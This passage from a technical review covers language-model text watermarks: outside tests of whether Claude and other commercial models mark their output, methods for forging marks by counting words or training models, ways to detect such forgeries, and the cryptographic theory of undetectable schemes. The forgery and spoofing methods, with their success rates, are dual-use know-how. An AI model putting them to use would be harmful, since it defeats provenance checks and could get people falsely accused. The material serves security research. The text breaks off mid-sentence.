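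A Unigram watermark needs a different approach because it uses the same green list in every context. Liu and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of other models, but they acknowledge that a consistent difference could come from the model itself. When they compared GPT-2 with only Llama 2 7B, they got a z-score of 14 without any watermark, above the 10 that they count as high confidence.

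Using several keys makes the watermark harder to detect from outside. When the software chose among eight keys for each answer, four with the opposite preferences to the other four, the similarity score fell from 0.34 to 0.16.

### Commercial models in 2024

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran their three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The nine p-values ranged from 0.135 to 0.998, so no test detected a watermark. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and two Gemini models with crafted prompts, and no similarity score exceeded 0.03. They called this strong evidence that the models had no watermark, but noted that they couldn't check.

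They were probably right. All these tests used developer APIs, whereas Google was marking text only in the Gemini app and website, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't announce their watermarks until 2026. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show how the tests would perform on a watermarked commercial model.

### Ten attempts on Claude

Anthropic's announcement let Desyatirikov test a commercial model that its provider says is watermarked. In September 2026 he ran the context test on that model, Claude Fable 5.1, in ten configurations, varying the length and type of context, the list of words and how he sent the requests. He found no sign of a watermark in nine of them. The tenth was uninformative because Fable gave the same word in 612 of 628 usable answers.

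The small number of answers doesn't explain this. Desyatirikov collected between five and thirteen for each combination, far fewer than the 100 in the original study, but on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that he marked with SynthID-Text, the test succeeded in all 30 trials with only three. A lack of choice doesn't explain it either. Fable's choices had 0.6 to 0.95 bits of entropy where he measured it, and the test usually succeeded on the small model even at 0.26 bits.

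A much weaker watermark could have escaped detection. With one tournament round instead of nine, the test succeeded in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers per combination. More answers hardly help because the test compares each shift with the variation between openings, which is a property of the model and doesn't shrink as the observer collects more data.

Masking may also explain why the test finds no watermark. The test includes the context in the prompt and has the model repeat it. If the operator's software counts the prompt when it masks repeated contexts, it leaves the next word unmarked. The test measures only that word, so it misses the watermark in the rest of the model's writing.

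On the small model, Desyatirikov's prompt-checking variant of SynthID-Text lowered the score from 9 out of 10 to 1, the same as without a watermark. This shows how the test can fail, but it doesn't explain why the test failed on Claude, whose masking rules are unknown.

### Repairing the test

The obvious fix is to have the model produce the context without seeing it in the prompt. Desyatirikov first described the context in words, but the description influenced the model's choice of the next word, and the test also flagged the unmarked open model as watermarked.

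He then compared two choices within a single answer, where masking should affect only one of them. This test worked on the open model but also gave a positive result for both Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic didn't list as watermarked at the time. The instructions had changed the models' first choice before any context could repeat. Fable chose "bananas" first in 42% of answers to one form of the request and 13% of answers to the other.

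In the final version, the model assembles a long string from pieces in the prompt, and the nine strings differ only in their last character. Desyatirikov checked this version on a larger open model, Qwen3-8B. The table gives the shift, which is the difference in one word's average share between the most and least favourable contexts, after adjusting for each opening. A shift of 0.5 is 50 percentage points.

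| How the context reaches the answer | SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text that counts the prompt | No watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model copies it from the prompt | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The model assembles it | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The original test misses one kind of watermark because of the masking problem. Assembling the context solves this, since the two marked versions now look the same. But it also creates a large shift in the unmarked model, whose preferences differ after different strings. The repaired test can therefore give a false positive when there is only an ordinary preference.

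### The shift on Claude Fable

With the final version, Desyatirikov measured a shift of 0.57 on Fable in September, compared with 0.12 on Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.07 on Haiku 4.5. Fable's answer was "kiwis" 72% of the time after one string and 19% after another. Neither Sonnet 5 nor Haiku 4.5 was on Anthropic's list of marked models at the time.

By 8 November, Anthropic had added both models to the list, and Desyatirikov repeated the test on them with the same prompts. He also tested two newer models that had been watermarked since their release. The last column gives the correlation between each model's November pattern across the nine contexts and Fable's September pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

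| Model | September | November | Correlation with Fable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | not repeated | |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Sonnet 5 provides the best evidence of a watermark. Its shift quadrupled after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, and its preferences now rise and fall in nearly the same contexts as Fable's. If Fable had merely picked up these preferences in training, that wouldn't explain why Sonnet 5 acquired them between September and November. The comparison assumes that nothing else about Sonnet 5 changed in that time, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

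Haiku 4.5 showed no clear shift even after Anthropic listed it, and Desyatirikov does not explain why. It is one of the older models that may lose the mark at unusual sampling settings, but he used the defaults. Haiku 4.5 also copied the string correctly in only 46% of answers, compared with 83% for Sonnet 5, which might have made a shift harder to detect.

The formal result for Fable is inconclusive. Before collecting the main data, Desyatirikov wrote down the criteria for a detection, one of which was that refusals must not depend on the context. The planned statistic reached its threshold, with a p-value of 0.0005. But Fable's safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some contexts more than twice as often as others. Uneven refusals can create a pattern even without a watermark. Another reasonable way of estimating the noise would have raised the p-value to 0.055.

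No model refused anything in November, so the filter probably doesn't explain the pattern that Sonnet 5 shares with Fable. However, Sonnet 5's p-value was 0.016, and the November plan counted a result as a detection only if the p-value was below 0.01. Sonnet 5.5's p-value was below 0.01, but the plan listed the test of that model only as exploratory.

Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation. If he is right, Claude doesn't use a new, unrelated key for each request, because with new keys the preference would average out over thousands of separate answers. Claude could still use a small set of keys. The close match between Fable in September and the other models in November would also suggest that Anthropic used the same keys across several models and kept them for about two months. If he has also correctly inferred how Claude splits digits into tokens,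 the context is at most fourteen tokens long.

This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that readers can't distinguish marked text from unmarked text. That statement is about someone reading a response, whereas Desyatirikov compared 4,965 usable answers from Fable alone. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured SynthID-Text on two open models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did.

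### What a null and a rejection establish

A presence test that finds nothing rules out only the watermarks it could have detected. The context test can detect only watermarks that are strong enough, use a context within the part of the text the observer controls, keep reasonably stable keys and are active on the word the observer measures. The ten attempts on Claude are therefore good evidence against a strong, short-context watermark that ignores the prompt, but almost no evidence against one that takes the prompt into account.

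The same applies to weak watermarks. A test might detect a one-round tournament watermark only 13% of the time. If someone thought this watermark and no watermark were equally likely before the test, they should still give the watermark a probability of about 47% after a null result.

A positive result shows that word choice varies with the context more consistently than it would by chance, but not why. With 50 answers per combination, the repaired test reported a watermark on the unmarked Qwen3-8B in all five trials. The unmarked model scored between 3 and 6, compared with 7 to 9 for the marked versions. Fable's score of 4 falls within the unmarked range, though scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

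Comparing a model with its siblings rules out preferences that they all share, but not one peculiar to that model. A stronger test compares the same model with the watermark on and off. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a design that assumes the provider gives a trusted auditor a switch for the watermark but keeps the key and the method secret. No such switch was available for Claude, so Desyatirikov had to use Anthropic's changing list of marked models instead.

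Nemecek and colleagues call for providers to release matched outputs with and without the watermark, mainly to settle disputes about quality. Outsiders could also use these outputs to check a presence test. Nemecek and colleagues argue that evidence about a family of watermarks isn't evidence about a particular deployment. The difference between the test's record on open models and its first ten results on Claude supports this argument.

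Desyatirikov has requested access to Anthropic's detector, which could confirm whether the answers he collected are watermarked. He notes that even a positive result wouldn't prove that the watermark caused the shift.

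## Learning a watermark's preferences by counting words

Once observers know that a model marks its text, they can try to learn which words the key favours. They can count how often each word follows each context in marked text and compare the counts with those in ordinary text.

Suppose the green words in some context have half the total probability, and the watermark has the strength that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, δ = 2. Each green word becomes 1.76 times as likely as it was without the watermark, and each red word 0.24 times as likely. If a word ordinarily follows this context 10% of the time, then in 480 occurrences of the context it would appear about 48 times without a watermark, 85 times if it is green and 11 times if it is red. Chance usually moves such counts by fewer than ten, so the three cases are easy to tell apart. In ten occurrences of the context, the expected counts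 are 1, 1.8 and 0.2, and chance can easily hide the differences.

The thief who stole the hospital records also compared counts with figures from another source. But the thief couldn't read the ciphertexts and had to work out which value each one stood for, so values with similar frequencies were easy to confuse. A watermark observer can read every word and only has to judge whether it is more or less common than usual, so it doesn't matter if two words are equally common. Wrong estimates of the usual frequencies are a bigger problem for the observer than for the thief, because the observer compares the sizes of frequencies, while the thief needed only their order.

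The larger difference is that an encrypted column has only one dictionary, so a thief can use every row to help complete it. A watermark that depends on the preceding words has a separate green list for each context, as if the hospital had encrypted each ward's records under its own key. Learning which words are on the green list after "cold and" doesn't help with the list after "warm and".

### How often contexts recur

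The table below assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, as in the earlier examples. In the best-known counting experiment, Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens each, for a total of at most 24 million. The last column shows how often each context would appear in that much text if all contexts were equally common.

| Preceding tokens used | Possible contexts | Average appearances in 24 million tokens |
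| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 24 million |
| 1 | 50,000 | 480 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 0.01 |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 0.0000002 |

These averages make long contexts look safer than they are. Some phrases are much more common than others, and a three-token phrase that occurs once in every 10,000 tokens would still appear 2,400 times. A forger can also choose to use common phrases, and needs to know only some of the green words that can follow each one.

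In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, about 80% of the tokens in marked passages were green. An observer who has seen a word follow a context just once can therefore guess that the word is green there and be right about four times in five. Counting more appearances makes the guess more reliable, but the observer must have seen the context at least once.

### From 181 words to 30,000 responses

Sadasivan and colleagues tried the idea in 2023 on green lists that depend on one preceding token. They counted pairs among 181 common English words, according to *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That leaves about 33,000 pairs to learn, compared with 2.5 billion for a full vocabulary.

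Jovanović and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. A person wrote the forged text by hand, and the approach didn't carry over to models trained to follow instructions. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same method, its forgeries scored at about chance level.

Jovanović and colleagues automated the process in 2024. They tested open models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but their 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. A different model then wrote the forgeries, which averaged about 450 tokens and answered prompts from collections that the team hadn't used for learning. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged it reasonably well written and it was flagged as watermarked by a detector that wrongly flags one unmarked text in a thousand.

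The table gives the results for one of the forger's models, Mistral-7B. The ranges cover two victim models and several sets of prompts.

| Green-list scheme | Preceding tokens in the window | Successful forgeries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | 0 | 79–85% |
| One-token list | 1 | 82–96% |
| SelfHash | 3, plus the candidate itself | 80–87% |
| Sum | 3 | 54–77% |

Unigram has only one list to learn, yet the forger did no better against it than against the one-token scheme. Incomplete knowledge of Unigram's list probably wasn't the main obstacle, since a forgery could also fail because it was poorly written.

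The Sum variant adds up the hash values of three tokens, so the result depends on which tokens are in the window but not on their order. It was the hardest to forge, as expected given its larger number of contexts, but more than half of the forgeries still passed a detector that should accept only one unmarked text in a thousand.

Against SelfHash, success levelled off at around 10,000 queries. The observer had presumably seen most of the common contexts by then, and further responses mainly added rare ones.

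### Why SelfHash leaked more than its window suggests

SelfHash's window is at least as long as the Sum variant's, but at most two tokens decide whether a candidate is green: the candidate itself and the token with the smallest hash value, which may also be the candidate. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion ways to pair a candidate with another token, and only about half of them can occur, because the smallest value can't be larger than the candidate's own. By this count, SelfHash has no more colours to learn than a one-token green list, which has 2.5 billion, one for each word on each of its 50,000 lists. A scheme that chose its green list from three tokens in order would have about 6 × 10¹⁸.

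Some of those secrets are also much easier to learn than others. If hash values are spread evenly among its neighbours, a token whose own value is in the lowest 1% will have the smallest value in about 97% of the windows where it appears. Such a token is nearly always the same colour when it is the candidate, much as it would be under Unigram. When it comes before the candidate, it determines the colour of almost every candidate, whatever the other two tokens are. An observer can therefore combine the counts from all those windows instead of counting each one separately.

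Jovanović and colleagues tested how much incomplete contexts helped by removing the part of their method that uses them. With 30,000 responses and a detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a million, average success fell from about 80% to below 50%. Much of the leak therefore comes from how SelfHash combines tokens, but counting complete windows still revealed a lot.

### Forgers that learn by training

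An observer can also learn a watermark's preferences without explicit counts by training a model on marked text, as Gu and colleagues did. A forger using this method doesn't need to know how the scheme works, but has less control over what the model learns.

Training a model on marked text can take a lot of data. *Discovering spoofing attempts on language model watermarks* follows Gu and colleagues' set-up with 640,000 marked texts of 256 tokens each, about seven times as many tokens as Jovanović and colleagues could have collected. The trained model could forge watermarks whose green lists depend on one or two preceding tokens, but not reliably those that depend on three. Training also worked against Gumbel sampling and a fixed key sequence, where the counting method didn't apply.

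Later teams trained on much less text. Carmona and colleagues used 10,000 marked texts, and the detector accepted 97% to 100% of their Unigram forgeries. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, trained models on 10,000 pairs of texts and marked rewrites, but succeeded only 14% to 28% of the time against the same scheme. The tasks differed, since Huang's models had to reword a given text and preserve its meaning, but the gap is still surprising for a watermark with a single list.

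Huang and colleagues also propose a method that needs only 100 such pairs. It succeeded in 52% to 58% of attempts against one-token green lists and about as often against Unigram. If the forger learned the key's preferences, it used very little evidence, because 100 rewrites of 500 tokens each contain an average of one token for each one-token context.

Two of their other results suggest that something else contributed. Against PF, a watermark that changes how the software draws tokens, doubling the number of pairs from 100 to 200 cut the success rate from about 61% to 25%, even though more examples should help a forger who is learning preferences. A forger trained on a green-list scheme called SWEET also got past PF's detector 47% of the time, although SWEET's lists shouldn't reveal PF's preferences unless the two implementations share pseudorandom values. The forger may partly have learned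 a style of writing that happens to score well.

### The same method in four tests

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MarkSec* that results from studies of watermark attacks are hard to compare because the studies use different models, budgets and detector thresholds. Jovanović and colleagues' method is a good example, because three other teams have rerun it on simple green lists.

| Tested by | Detector's false alarm rate | Successful forgeries |
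| --- | --- | --- |
| Jovanović and colleagues | 0.1% | 82–96% |
| Carmona and colleagues | 5% | 90–94% |
| An and colleagues | 1% | 10–42% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1% | 6–19% |

The third row comes from *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025), which used the method as a baseline for its own. Differences in the detectors' thresholds can't explain the pattern, because the strictest detector accepted far more forgeries than the two set at 1%.

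The difference is partly due to what the forgers knew. Jovanović's and Carmona's forgers knew the design of the watermark. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the forger doesn't know which preceding tokens matter, so they ran only the part of the method that looks at all three preceding tokens. When the list depends on only one token, this spreads the evidence over a huge number of contexts. They also gave the method at most 4 million tokens of marked text, a sixth of the original maximum.

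A forger's success also depends on which model the forger uses. Against simple green lists, Zhang and colleagues' improved method, Adaptive Stealing, succeeded in 90% to 98% of attempts when the forger's model shared the victim's vocabulary, but in 36% to 48% when it split text into different tokens. A forger who targets a commercial model may not be able to find another model with the same vocabulary.

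Finally, a detector may accept forged text that is too poor to convince a reader. Li and colleagues tested a forging method that also uses the victim model's token probabilities. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of its forgeries of a green-list watermark, but only 47% to 64% passed when they also had to meet a quality standard.

### Does counting work against SynthID-Text?

These differences matter most for SynthID-Text, which Google uses and Anthropic based its watermark on. Carmona and colleagues conclude that this family "cannot be forged", but two other teams report successful forgeries.

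Carmona and colleagues tested three kinds of forger. One counted words in 200 marked texts, one used Jovanović's method on 5,000 to 12,000, and one trained a model on 10,000. Each wrote 600 texts of 200 tokens, which were checked by a detector with a 5% false alarm rate. The best forger for each scheme succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts against Unigram and green lists based on one preceding token. Against SynthID-Text, DiPmark and green lists based on four preceding tokens, the best rate was only 5% to 9%, not far above the false alarm rate.

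The study's most useful feature is a control in which the counting forger favoured a random list of words instead of the one it had learned. This showed how many texts would pass without any knowledge of the key. Against SynthID-Text, the random list did about as well as the learned one, with both near 5%. Against Unigram on one of the two victim models, the random list passed 43% of the time. This is probably because Unigram uses the same green list for every text, so a forger that happens to overuse a few green words gets a high score. Without the control, the counting forger's 97% success rate on that model would have seemed to come almost entirely from learning.

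The negative results vary in strength. Only the counting forger, with its 200 texts, was tested on the four-token lists. It would almost never have seen the same four tokens twice, so its failure is weak evidence that someone with thousands of texts would fail too. The stronger forgers were tested on SynthID-Text, and on one victim model they reached 9%. If the 600 texts are independent, that is more than four standard deviations above 5%. The forgers may have learned a little, or their writing may have differed from the text used to set the threshold.

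Zhang and colleagues' Adaptive Stealing also used 10,000 marked texts, each 400 tokens long. Against SynthID-Text, they emphasise their success in removing the watermark. When they tried to forge it, only 4% to 13% of texts passed as marked at a 1% false alarm rate. The forgeries scored 0.504 to 0.507 on average, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for genuine marked text and an expected 0.5 for unmarked text, so they carried roughly 6% to 8% of the genuine signal.

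The forgeries still passed at several times the nominal false alarm rate, and a randomly chosen forgery outscored a randomly chosen unmarked text 63% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. In these tests, the forger's model had a different vocabulary from the victims' models, so a better-matched model might do better. But the tests had no random-list control, so it is unclear how much of the excess over chance came from knowledge of the key.

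Zhang and colleagues also report forging green lists with three-token contexts, but their "Left" lists depend only on the leftmost token of the window, so there are 50,000 lists however long the window is. When they lengthened the window to four tokens, the forgeries became much weaker, because their method uses only the previous three tokens and so missed the one that determined the list. Neither result tests whether lists that depend on more tokens are harder to learn, so neither contradicts Carmona's results for longer contexts.

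The strongest evidence against Carmona and colleagues' claim comes from An and colleagues. They trained a model on about 10,000 watermarked texts, then used the differences between the trained and untrained versions to strengthen the preferences it had learned. On creative writing prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, 84% to 89% of their SynthID-Text forgeries passed at a nominal 1% false alarm rate, but they had also trained the model on material from Dolly. On book reports, 6% to 13% of the forgeries passed.

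| Test on SynthID-Text | Nominal false alarm rate | Text without the learned preferences that passed | Forgeries that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmona and colleagues, counting forger | 5% | 5% | 5–6% |
| Carmona and colleagues, stronger forgers | 5% | – | 5–9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1% | – | 4–13% |
| An and colleagues, Dolly | 1% | 6–15% | 84–89% |
| An and colleagues, book reports | 1% | 7–9% | 6–13% |

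The figures that An and colleagues report for unmarked text are well above the 1% they should be, so their threshold was too lenient for this kind of writing. This hardly affects the Dolly result, but it means the book reports show almost no sign of learning.

The contrast is consistent with how often contexts recur. An and colleagues' forgeries of simple green lists passed 70% to 99% of the time on book reports, because one-token contexts occur in every kind of text. SynthID-Text uses several preceding tokens as context, so the phrases a model learned from Dolly would recur mainly in similar answers. Repetition might also have helped the Dolly forgeries pass. They were more predictable than unmarked text from the same models. An and colleagues take this as a sign of quality, but repetitive text is also predictable, and a detector that counts repeated phrases more than once would give it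 too high a score.

Carmona and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong, but their results hold for a forger who has around 10,000 marked texts and wants to write about a different topic. Someone who needs forgeries only in a narrow genre, such as product reviews or standard letters, could collect marked text in that genre. An and colleagues' Dolly result suggests that this might work, but the experiment needs repeating with a random-list control.

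A low success rate is also less reassuring if the forger can use a detector. With a 10% chance per attempt, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one accepted text, but the forger needs a detector to tell which one to use. Jovanović and colleagues found that choosing the best of five attempts, which in practice requires a detector, raised their success rate from about 80% to nearly 100%.

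### Traces of partial knowledge

Forgers who learn a watermark's preferences from marked text know them only for the contexts they have seen, which can make their forgeries detectable. *Discovering spoofing attempts on language model watermarks* uses this gap in their knowledge to tell forged text from genuine marked text, even when both have the same score.

The forger described earlier had a table that covered 80 of the 200 positions in a passage. At those positions, 72 tokens (90%) were green, compared with about 60 (50%) at the other 120. In a genuine marked passage with the same total of 132 green tokens, both groups would be about 66% green. A provider who knew which contexts the forger had learned could easily spot the difference, even in such a short text.

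Providers can guess that a forger has learned common phrases better than rare ones. The test therefore checks whether green tokens are concentrated in phrases that are frequent in a large collection of ordinary text. But genuine text isn't evenly green either. After a common phrase there is often only one sensible next word, so the watermark has little influence there. To allow for this, the provider has its own model continue from the opening of the suspicious text, then compares the pattern of green tokens in the two versions.

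The table shows the share of forgeries that the test caught when it wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine marked texts.

| Forger | Preceding tokens used | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% |
| Counting | 2 | 16% | 37% | 91% |
| Counting | 3 | 47% | 85% | 100% |
| Trained model | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% |
| Trained model | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% |

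The test works on both kinds of forger, which supports the idea that the traces come from the forgers' limited knowledge and not from a flaw in one method. It identified forgeries more readily with three-token contexts than with two-token ones, but the comparison is confounded because the team used a much stronger watermark with three-token contexts so that enough forgeries would pass the detector.

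A provider can reach the 3,000 tokens by joining several texts from the same source, so ten forged reviews of 300 tokens from one account would be enough. The test also kept its error rate when people had edited the genuine text. But only the provider can run it, since it requires both the key and the model. It also doesn't apply to forgers who make small changes to a genuine passage instead of learning the preferences. The team expects that a forger who adapts while learning the lists might avoid leaving these traces.

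The test would give little help to someone falsely accused over a single forged email. It missed between 38% and 84% of forgeries at 500 tokens, and most emails are shorter.

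## Distortion-free and undetectable: secrecy for one text and for many

A forger can learn a watermark by counting words because the same preferences recur across answers. Gumbel sampling and Google's tournament are distortion-free, meaning that they leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all keys. This guarantee covers only a single token or a single answer, so it doesn't stop a forger who collects thousands of answers under one key. A stronger guarantee, undetectability, does cover thousands of answers, but schemes that provide it need longer text, run more slowly and are less resistant to editing.

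### One token, one text, many texts

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of the distortion-free guarantee in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. In the formulas, P is a probability under the ordinary model, P_k is the probability under the model marked with key k, and E_k is the average over all keys.

| Level | Condition |
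| --- | --- |
| One token | P(token) = E_k[P_k(token)] |
| One text | P(text) = E_k[P_k(text)] |
| Many texts | P(text 1) × P(text 2) × … = E_k[P_k(text 1) × P_k(text 2) × …] |

The last line takes the average after the multiplication because one key produces all the texts. An average of products can differ from a product of averages, so a scheme can meet the second condition and fail the third.

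Suppose a prompt asks the model to call a coin toss, and the model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. Under one key, Gumbel sampling always gives the same answer to this prompt. Half of all keys give "heads" and half give "tails", so averaged over all keys, a single answer is still equally likely to be either. The table shows what happens when someone asks twice, again averaged over all keys. The last column is for a weaker watermark that changes the even chance to 70 to 30.

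| Two answers | No watermark | Gumbel sampling | 70-to-30 preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% | 29% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% | 21% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% | 21% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% | 29% |

In every column, each answer is "heads" half the time when averaged over keys, but only the first column has the right probabilities for the pair. A customer sees only the answers from one key, which the operator picked before the first question. With Gumbel sampling, the customer therefore gets, for example, "tails" ten times in a row, which a fair coin would produce once in 1,024 tries.

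Green lists fail even the first condition. Gumbel sampling and tournament sampling meet the first, and with repeated-context masking they also meet the second. A fixed key sequence meets the second as long as no answer is longer than the sequence. None of these methods meets the third.

### Why keys must eventually collide

A key collision occurs when a model's outputs use the same pseudorandom values in two places. The values depend on the secret key and on an input that changes from token to token, and Wu and colleagues point out that existing schemes have a limited supply of these inputs. The number of possible windows of preceding tokens is finite, as is the number of entries in a fixed key sequence. A scheme that uses only a token's position has as many inputs as the longest text has tokens, typically 10,000 to a million. A model that generates enough answers will run out of new inputs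 under any of these schemes.

The obvious remedy is a new secret key for every answer, but each extra key that the detector has to try adds false alarms. If each key has a false alarm rate of p, then M keys together have a rate of

1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is one in a million, a million keys give a combined false alarm rate of 63%, and ten million give 99.995%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of secret keys must stay finite, so collisions are inevitable under existing ways of drawing keys. An operator could offset some of the false alarms with a stricter threshold and longer texts, so the number of keys can still be large, though not unlimited.

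Christ and Gunn (2024) point out in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that an operator who picks one of many stored random sequences for each answer can store only as many as the detector has time to check. An observer with a similar amount of computing time can therefore collect enough answers to see the sequences repeat.

Once keys collide, no watermark can meet the condition for many texts. Wu and colleagues prove this by measuring how far a single key moves the model's probabilities. For Gumbel sampling the distance, averaged over keys, is

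1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over all tokens. This is 0.5 for the coin question, 0.9 for a choice among ten equally likely words, and 0.02 when one word has a probability of 99%. Under collisions, a scheme meets the third condition only if the distance is zero for every possible set of probabilities. In that case the key has no effect and there is no watermark.

### What repetition does to a hundred answers

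Wu and colleagues also designed the beta-watermark, which limits the distance. It uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary, then scales the first half of the total probability down to β and the second half up to 1 − β. With β = 0.3, the odds for the coin question become 70 to 30. With β = 0.5, the probabilities don't change.

The comparison of designs used 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, it measured how far the average quality score of the 100 answers was from the unmarked model's average. The middle column gives this gap for translation in BLEU, a common score for how closely a translation matches a human one. The last column comes from a separate test on open-ended text.

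| Design | Gap in translation score | Texts detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two unmarked runs | 0.77 | |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0.3 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 71% |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0 | 1.24 | 95% |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 24% |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 1.47 | 77% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 3.78 | 99% |
| Gumbel sampling | 5.64 | not reported |

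Gumbel sampling, which is distortion-free for one token, had a larger gap than a strong green list, which isn't distortion-free. Its translations weren't necessarily worse, since the team found no significant loss of quality with the distortion-free schemes when they generated only one answer per prompt. The gap probably arises because a hundred Gumbel answers to one prompt are nearly identical, so an unusually good or bad translation doesn't average out.

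The beta-watermark has a smaller gap. At β = 0.3, it is almost indistinguishable from an unmarked model by this measure, but the detector misses most of the texts.

### The undetectability game

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define secrecy through a game instead of an average over keys. An observer has the ordinary model, including its probabilities, and a second system that is either the same model or its marked version. The observer can send any prompts to both and can choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers, which is what cryptographers mean by adaptive queries. At the end, the observer guesses whether the second system has a watermark. The watermark is undetectable if, for every observer with realistic computing power,

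|Pr[guess "marked" when it is marked] − Pr[guess "marked" when it isn't]| ≤ negligible

A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows, where λ is a security parameter that also sets the length of the key. A working system needs an actual number, and *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) uses e^−λ in its experiments, about two in a billion at λ = 20.

The game closely follows the chosen-plaintext game for encryption, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines undetectability directly in terms of an observer's advantage in that game. In both games, the observer chooses the inputs, and only the key is secret. But the watermark observer has to tell whether there is a watermark at all, rather than which of two messages the sender encrypted. The watermark observer also has access to the unmarked model for comparison, which a customer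 of a commercial service usually lacks. A scheme that passes is therefore safe from observers who are better equipped than those who tested Claude from outside.

Gumbel sampling fails the game as quickly as deterministic encryption fails its own. The observer asks the coin question ten times and guesses "marked" if all ten answers match. The observer is always right about a marked model and is wrong about an unmarked one in only one of 512 games on average. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* also classifies green lists, Unigram and the fixed key sequence as detectable under the same definition.

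### A seed that almost never recurs

A watermark can't attach a fresh random number to each text, as probabilistic encryption does, but the first part of an answer is itself random. Christ and colleagues use it as the missing number, in four steps:

1. Write each token as a string of bits, so that the model only ever chooses between 0 and 1. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs 17 bits per token.
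2. Draw bits in the ordinary way, without a watermark. For each bit, add −log₂ p to a running total, where p is the probability the model gave to the bit that came up.
3. When the total reaches λ, save everything written so far as the seed, r.
4. At each later position i, compute a number between 0 and 1 from the key, the seed and i. Write 1 if this number is at most the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise write 0.

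The running total is the empirical entropy, a measure of how surprising this particular text is. A token with a probability of 40% adds 1.3 bits, and one with a probability of 99% adds about 0.01. If λ is 128 and each token adds two bits on average, the first 64 tokens form the seed and carry no mark.

The detector has the key but not the position where the seed ended, so it tries every opening stretch of the text as the seed. For each one, it recomputes the pseudorandom number u at every later position and scores the bit as ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The software writes a 1 only when u is small enough, so marked text tends to score higher. Unmarked bits score 1 on average, and marked ones score 1 + H ln 2, where H is the entropy of the choice in bits. The detector accepts the text as marked if, for at least one candidate seed, the total score of the n remaining bits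 exceeds n + λ√n.

### Why more queries don't help

Suppose an observer has already received many answers and sends another prompt. The software draws the new seed exactly as the ordinary model would, so the seed itself doesn't reveal the watermark. If the seed differs from every earlier one, the pseudorandom function receives new inputs and returns numbers that look freshly random. The rest of the answer then looks ordinary too, so the observer could detect the watermark only if a seed repeated.

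An observer might try to force a repeat by asking the model to copy an earlier answer word for word. But each word is then almost certain and adds almost nothing to the total, so the software may never collect enough entropy to start marking. It can accept an old stretch as a seed again only if that stretch has a probability of at most 2^−λ under the new prompt. After t − 1 answers, the chance that the next seed matches an earlier one is therefore at most

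(t − 1) × 2^−λ

For a quadrillion answers at λ = 128, these chances add up to about one in 700 million. The proof covers any polynomial number of queries, meaning any number that grows no faster than a fixed power of λ, because 2^−λ shrinks faster than any such number grows.

The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from them. An efficient observer who could win the game without a repeated seed could also tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, which is infeasible if the function is secure.

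Wu and colleagues classify this scheme as using only a token's position, so they count it as failing across many texts. Their description omits the seed that makes reuse extremely rare. They acknowledge that a new way of drawing keys from an unlimited supply could avoid collisions.

Even so, the scheme doesn't match the ordinary model exactly. Christ and colleagues prove that an observer with unlimited computing time can detect any useful watermark by comparing about 10K/ε² answers from the watermarked model with as many from the ordinary one, where K is the key's length in bits and ε is the share of marked answers that the detector recognises. With a 128-bit key and half the marked answers recognised, that is 5,120 answers from each model. The observer would then run the detector with all 2¹²⁸ keys to see whether any key makes it accept far more answers from one model than from the other.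 Only the computing time needed for that search protects the watermark, as it protects the key in other designs.

### The length in the proof

The operator needs much more entropy to detect the watermark than to keep it secret. For the version that can recognise an excerpt, Christ and colleagues prove that detection almost always succeeds if a stretch of ℓ binary tokens contains at least

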